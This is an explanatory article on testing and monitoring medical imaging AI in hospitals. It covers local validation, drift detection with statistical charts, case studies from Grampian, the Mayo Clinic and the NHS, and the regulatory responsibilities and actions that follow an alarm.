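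A local test can also miss a shortcut that works on local patients. A pneumothorax detector may rely on visible chest drains, which are used to treat the condition, so a hospital has to test it separately on patients without drains.

### What a small hospital can do

Many hospitals can't do all of this testing. A small hospital that sees 50 cases of a disease a year would need almost three years to collect 138, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. The radiologists who would have to provide the reference diagnoses are often the ones whose workload the tool was supposed to reduce. If regulators made the full test compulsory, small hospitals might have to do without a tool that would help their patients.

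Hospitals can share part of the testing. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* describes an evaluation in which manufacturers submitted their tuberculosis software and the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics assessed it on an independent validation platform. Shared testing like this can rule out weak products for everyone, though each programme still has to choose its own threshold. Hospitals could also set up a shared registry of images with verified diagnoses. Ten hospitals that each contribute 14 cases would have 140. The combined result would be most useful if the hospitals had the same scanners and similar patients, because an average over ten hospitals can hide a failure at one.

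Manufacturers can help too. In the Manila project, the manufacturer trained a radiologist and a radiographer to install and use the software. A manufacturer could also run the hospital's images through the software and calculate the results, but it benefits if the software passes, so the hospital should choose the cases and withhold the diagnoses until the manufacturer has returned the scores.

A very small test can detect a large failure. If the convolutional network had kept its 42.4% sensitivity for oedema at Stanford, the chance of it missing all ten of ten patients would have been 0.576¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Ten verified cases would therefore have been enough to signal a problem, although they would have given only a very rough estimate of the sensitivity. Comparing the share of images flagged on each scanner requires no diagnoses. A small hospital could do these two checks itself and rely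 on shared evidence for a precise estimate of accuracy.

### Repeating the test

A local test result applies to the software version, scanners and patients in the test. Navarro-Ballester argues that hospitals must reassess performance regularly, because diseases, imaging technology and local practice all change while most tools stay the same. In recurring local validation, a hospital repeats the test at fixed intervals and after any major change. Later rounds take less work because the staff already have a procedure and agreed limits. The hospital can reuse archived images to compare software versions, but it needs new images to test a new scanner.

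Even a software update that improves performance can make a new threshold necessary. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, version 7 of CAD4TB, the software used in Manila, performed significantly better overall than version 6. But at a threshold of 50, sensitivity was 97% with version 6 and 90% with version 7, so a TB programme that installed the update and kept the threshold at 50 would have missed about three times as many cases.

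## How can failures be noticed after a system is in use?

A hospital that repeats its local test yearly could use a failing system for months before the next test. Meanwhile, an engineer may upgrade a scanner's software, or a new referral policy may change which patients arrive. Researchers use the term "drift" for dataset shift that develops at a site already using the system. Between tests, staff can monitor the images going in, the share of cases the system flags, and the errors found once doctors have confirmed the diagnoses, though the earliest of these signals are the weakest evidence that patients are at risk.

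### Three signals and their delays

Suppose a breast screening service examines 1,000 women a week, seven of whom turn out to have cancer, and its AI system normally flags 5% of the examinations.

| Signal | Delay in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the input images | Minutes to weeks | The change may be harmless |
| Change in the share flagged | One week for a large change, about 12 for a small one | A fall in sensitivity hardly affects it |
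| Errors against confirmed diagnoses | About 12 weeks, plus follow-up | Slow and laborious |

The simplest way to check the images is to read their file headers, which immediately show when a new scanner or software version has appeared. For changes that the headers don't record, staff can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this using one number per image, such as its average brightness.

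1. Staff choose 1,000 reference images from a period when the system passed its local test.
2. They take this week's 1,000 images and calculate the brightness of every image in both sets.
3. For each brightness value, they work out what share of each set lies at or below it. At 0.40, this might be 60% of the reference images and 52% of this week's.
4. They find the largest gap between the two shares at any value. Suppose it is this one, 0.08.
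5. They compare it with 1.36 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.061, a limit that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

The gap is larger than the limit, so the images have probably changed. But a weekly test at this limit will give two or three false alarms a year, and 20 weekly tests on different features will give about one a week. A stricter limit of 0.073 reduces false alarms to 1% of tests. The same procedure works on the system's scores.

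To monitor the share flagged, staff can use a control chart, which plots a figure over time together with the range it should normally stay in. With 1,000 examinations and an expected rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

An alarm set three standard deviations from the expected rate sounds when the rate rises above about 7.1% or falls below about 2.9%. If only chance affects the rate, a false alarm will occur roughly once every six or seven years. Rates in real clinics vary more than this from week to week, so staff should check the limits against their own past data.

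If the true rate jumps to 10%, the alarm will almost certainly sound in the first week. If it rises only to 6%, the chance of an alarm each week is about 8%, and the average wait is 12 weeks. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is quicker because it adds up small deviations. For example, staff could keep a running total, adding the number of flags above 55 each week or subtracting the number below 55, but never letting the total fall below zero. The alarm would sound when the total reached 25. At a true rate of 6%, the total grows by about five a week and usually reaches 25 within five or six weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay, and recommends that hospitals get statistical support when choosing a chart.

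No chart of this kind will reveal a moderate loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the system flags 0.7 fewer cancers a week, out of about 50 flags. To detect the fall, staff need confirmed cancers. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number required is

n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

At seven cancers a week, that takes just over 12 weeks. The count must also include missed cancers, some of which doctors find only at the next screening visit. In the UK, where women attend every three years, the full answer could arrive more than three years late. Staff can get an earlier but incomplete answer by counting the cancers that human readers found and the system missed.

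### A software upgrade in Scotland

The share of examinations flagged can be very informative when a machine causes the failure. Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran Mia, the program that South Birmingham's service tested silently, on past mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. All five mammography machines were the same model. With the manufacturer's preset threshold, the program flagged 47.7% of the examinations, while the service had recalled 5.0% of the women. The AUC was 0.95, so the program ranked the women well and the threshold was the problem.

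The manufacturer used local images to calculate a higher threshold. A monthly plot of the share flagged then showed a sudden jump on four of the machines, at different dates. According to the image headers, each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while the AI program had not changed.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI, monthly range | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
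| Recalled by the first human reader, monthly range | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The upgrade is a convincing explanation because the machines were upgraded on different dates. A change in which women attended would not have coincided with each machine's upgrade, and it would probably have affected the human readers too. The fifth machine was not upgraded during the study.

The final thresholds were 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for images from the new. With these, the program flagged 13.0% of examinations in the test data and 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader had recalled 5.4% of the women and detected 86.1% of those cancers. A service partway through such an upgrade would need both thresholds, because applying the higher one to images from the old software could miss cancers. The study was retrospective, so the jump affected no patients.

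Upgrades like this are routine. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data from 2023 and early 2024 on 498 UK mammography machines. The machines included seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Some upgrades alter contrast or the appearance of the skin's edge, and manufacturers' release notes don't always list every change. The audit examined settings, not AI accuracy, so it can't show how many of these differences affect the AI's results. Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that engineers sometimes can't reverse an upgrade. A hospital should therefore try an upgrade on a single machine first, and compare the share of mammograms flagged before and after.

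### What drift tests can detect

Two studies from 2024 measured how many images a drift test needs. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina. They created artificial shifts, for example by selecting only patients with other eye diseases, and compared three tests for detecting them. The test that performed best overall used a classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart, as described earlier for comparing a hospital's images with the training data.

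| Shift | Images needed from each source | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images of worse quality than any in the original data | 150 | 100% |
| More images of lower, but familiar, quality | 1,000 | 100% |
| More patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patients of one sex only | 30,500 | 79% |

How easily a shift could be detected was a poor guide to how much it mattered. The researchers' diabetic retinopathy model had the same sensitivity (66%) and specificity (98%) for men and women, so missing a change in the sex ratio would have done little harm. A shift towards patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect, but the model's sensitivity was higher in these patients (82%, against 58% in the others). Sensitivity also ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although the group with the lowest figure supplied only about 1% of the images.

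Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest radiographs from three hospital sites in Ontario and a model for detecting 14 findings. A test that combined features of the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, although the model's average AUC hardly changed.

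The team also created artificial shifts, using 4,000 images in each set. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. With only 500 images, it could not detect even a large increase in the proportion of men. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 radiographs, so an alarm could come too late to be useful.

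Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. But a hospital cares about drift mainly because it may reduce accuracy, and in this case the average AUC did not show a loss. The average could have hidden a loss for one finding, since results for single findings were more sensitive to the artificial shifts. Accuracy can also fall when the data drift. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a 2023 study of chest radiographs, a test based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method detected a switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machines, and the AUC also fell.

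*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between a shift that a test can detect and one that harms patients, in chest radiograph monitoring without labels. In practice, a drift alarm is most useful as a reason to confirm a batch of diagnoses sooner than planned.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic and in the NHS

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images, so a wrong output is usually easier to see than a missed cancer. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day. Each week, staff check how often each algorithm ran and whether the scanners, settings or patients have changed. Once a year, they review all the data and ask users for feedback.

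The simplest measure, the number of runs per week, exposed two failures when it dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the text label that scanners attach to a type of brain scan, and the hospital's software no longer recognised which images to send to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut off a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The clinic retired the program because it already had an alternative. No accuracy test would have found either problem, because the algorithms had produced no output to test.

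A third failure took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing, seemingly for a different reason each time. When staff analysed a year of cases together, they found that many crashes came from the very large images and thin slices produced by a new type of CT scanner. They stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model. The crashes had slowed specialists, who needed a median of 44 minutes to produce the images without the algorithm's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it.

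Before the Mayo Clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists were often the first to notice missing results. Cook and colleagues report earlier detection since then, but they give no figures on diagnostic accuracy or harm to patients. The clinic also has engineers who built the algorithms and can change them, which most hospitals lack.

Hospitals that buy AI software could use an outside service to monitor it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a service on two commercial chest radiograph products at two NHS trusts. Images stay at each hospital, and only summary results go to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image arrives. The study simulated live use by replaying old radiographs, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, the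 company behind the platform.

At the first site, the service marked 78 images as outliers, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or other visible problems. This count is not evidence of drift, because the researchers derived the outlier limit from the same images. They set it just above the value that 90% of the images fell below, a method that would mark nearly a tenth of almost any collection.

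CUSUM charts then tracked how often each product reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. The charts raised alarms for three findings with one product and one with the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers ran many charts, so they caution that some alarms may be due to chance.

The service also monitored the people using the software. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the software's results in ten sessions. At the first site, their agreement with the software stayed about the same. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83%, as estimated by the fitted model. The readers there may have learnt when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Luis and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses. The platform also deleted the second site's image and output data after 30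 days, before anyone had extracted them.

### When nobody reads the normal radiographs

Human readers provide much of the evidence that monitoring relies on. When a radiologist reads every image, each report is also a check on the software, and staff can review cases where the two disagree. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that this evidence disappears if software reports "normal" chest radiographs by itself. One Oxipit product already has European approval for this use. UK law currently forbids it because a human has to sign off the report.

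Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the radiographs that the software has labelled normal. Suppose the software labels 1,000 radiographs normal each week and a radiologist rereads 50 of them. If two in every 1,000 show a disease that the software missed, the radiologist will find one missed case every ten weeks on average. If the rate rises to ten in 1,000, the radiologist would expect to find about five in ten weeks, which is usually enough to notice the change. By then the software would have wrongly labelled about 100 radiographs normal.

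Checking a larger sample would reveal failures sooner but use up more of the time the software was meant to save. Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative, because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices, and a patient with a false "normal" report may not find out for months that anything was missed.

### Who is responsible

The manufacturer has to monitor its product after sale, which regulators call post-market surveillance. It can compare many hospitals and change the model, but it may not know that one of them has upgraded a scanner or begun to see different patients. The hospital knows this and holds the diagnoses needed to measure errors, so it has to run the local checks and report failures. The regulator sets the rules for monitoring and updates. Nash and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is liable for an error in an autonomous report. Manufacturers'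 instructions typically make the clinician responsible for decisions, which makes little sense if no clinician saw the image.

Most approved systems are "locked", meaning they don't learn from new cases. To improve one, the manufacturer has to retrain and retest it. In the US, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain future changes and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version matches the old one's accuracy on a fixed test set.

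This can get a correction to hospitals sooner, but an update that meets the plan's conditions may still behave differently at a particular site. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography program. Of 737 cancers found at screening, the old version gave a high risk score to 642 (87.1%) and the new version to 689 (93.5%). Raising everyone's scores, including those of women without cancer, would also produce this increase, so a hospital has to recheck its threshold, as with the CAD4TB update.

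Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet have turned such decisions into explicit rules. Their framework, AEGIS, published in October 2026, sorts each proposed update into one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, refer for clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, because that version and the proposed update can both be faulty. In that case, installing the update wouldn't solve the problem. The team tried the framework on a sepsis model, using past intensive care records, and on a program that outlines brain tumours. Newsbeast stresses that AEGIS only supports decisions, which remain with manufacturers and regulators. These two tests also don't establish that the rules would prevent harm in a hospital.

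In Europe, medical device law already requires post-market monitoring, and Article 72 of the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, subject to transition periods. Regulators and hospitals first have to know which products contain AI. Newsbeast cites a 2026 study that identified 386 such products in the European device database. The study identified only 28 of them from the database's own information.

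The FDA is also paying ECRI to gather independent evidence by building a surveillance system for AI devices in use, under a contract ECRI announced on 3 December 2026. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from their devices and publish the results through an online monitoring tool. It will also test selected devices in its own laboratory. Pooled data could reveal a failure too rare for any single hospital to notice, or one linked to a particular scanner. The pooled data won't replace local monitoring, because most hospitals and many devices will not be in the sample.

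### Pausing, recalibrating or withdrawing a system

After an alarm, staff should first look for a cause. If flags have risen on one machine since its upgrade and human recalls have not, the images are the likely reason. If both have risen on every machine, the patients may have changed, and the system may be right to flag more of them. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend deciding in advance which results should trigger action. A screening service or emergency department might agree on these rules:

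| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| An alarm with no known cause, in a system whose output can end a patient's assessment | Pause it and have people read the images |
| An alarm with no known cause, in a system that only changes the reading order | Warn the readers and investigate |
| Images from a scanner or software version that nobody has tested | Pause it for those images |
| A good AUC, but error rates outside the agreed limits | Recalibrate, then check the new threshold on fresh cases |
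| Failure confined to one scanner or patient group | Restrict it to the others |
| No threshold that meets the limits, or no practical way to measure errors | Withdraw it |

Recalibrating with a new threshold quickly brings the number of flags back to normal, but if the AUC has also fallen, the normal workload will hide the missed cases. Staff therefore need enough confirmed diagnoses to check how well the system ranks patients before they change the threshold, and they should pause a high-risk system while they collect those diagnoses.

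Pausing a system is only practical if people can take over its work. A service that has replaced its second reader with software needs a way to find another reader at short notice, or it will be under pressure to keep using a system it has doubts about.

Fixing the system also doesn't help the patients it has already assessed. If sensitivity fell 12 weeks before anyone noticed, the screening service has about 12,000 examinations from that period, most of them unflagged. Staff may have to reread the unflagged examinations from the affected machine, starting with those that scored just below the threshold. They therefore need a record of every score, software version and threshold, kept for much longer than 30 days.
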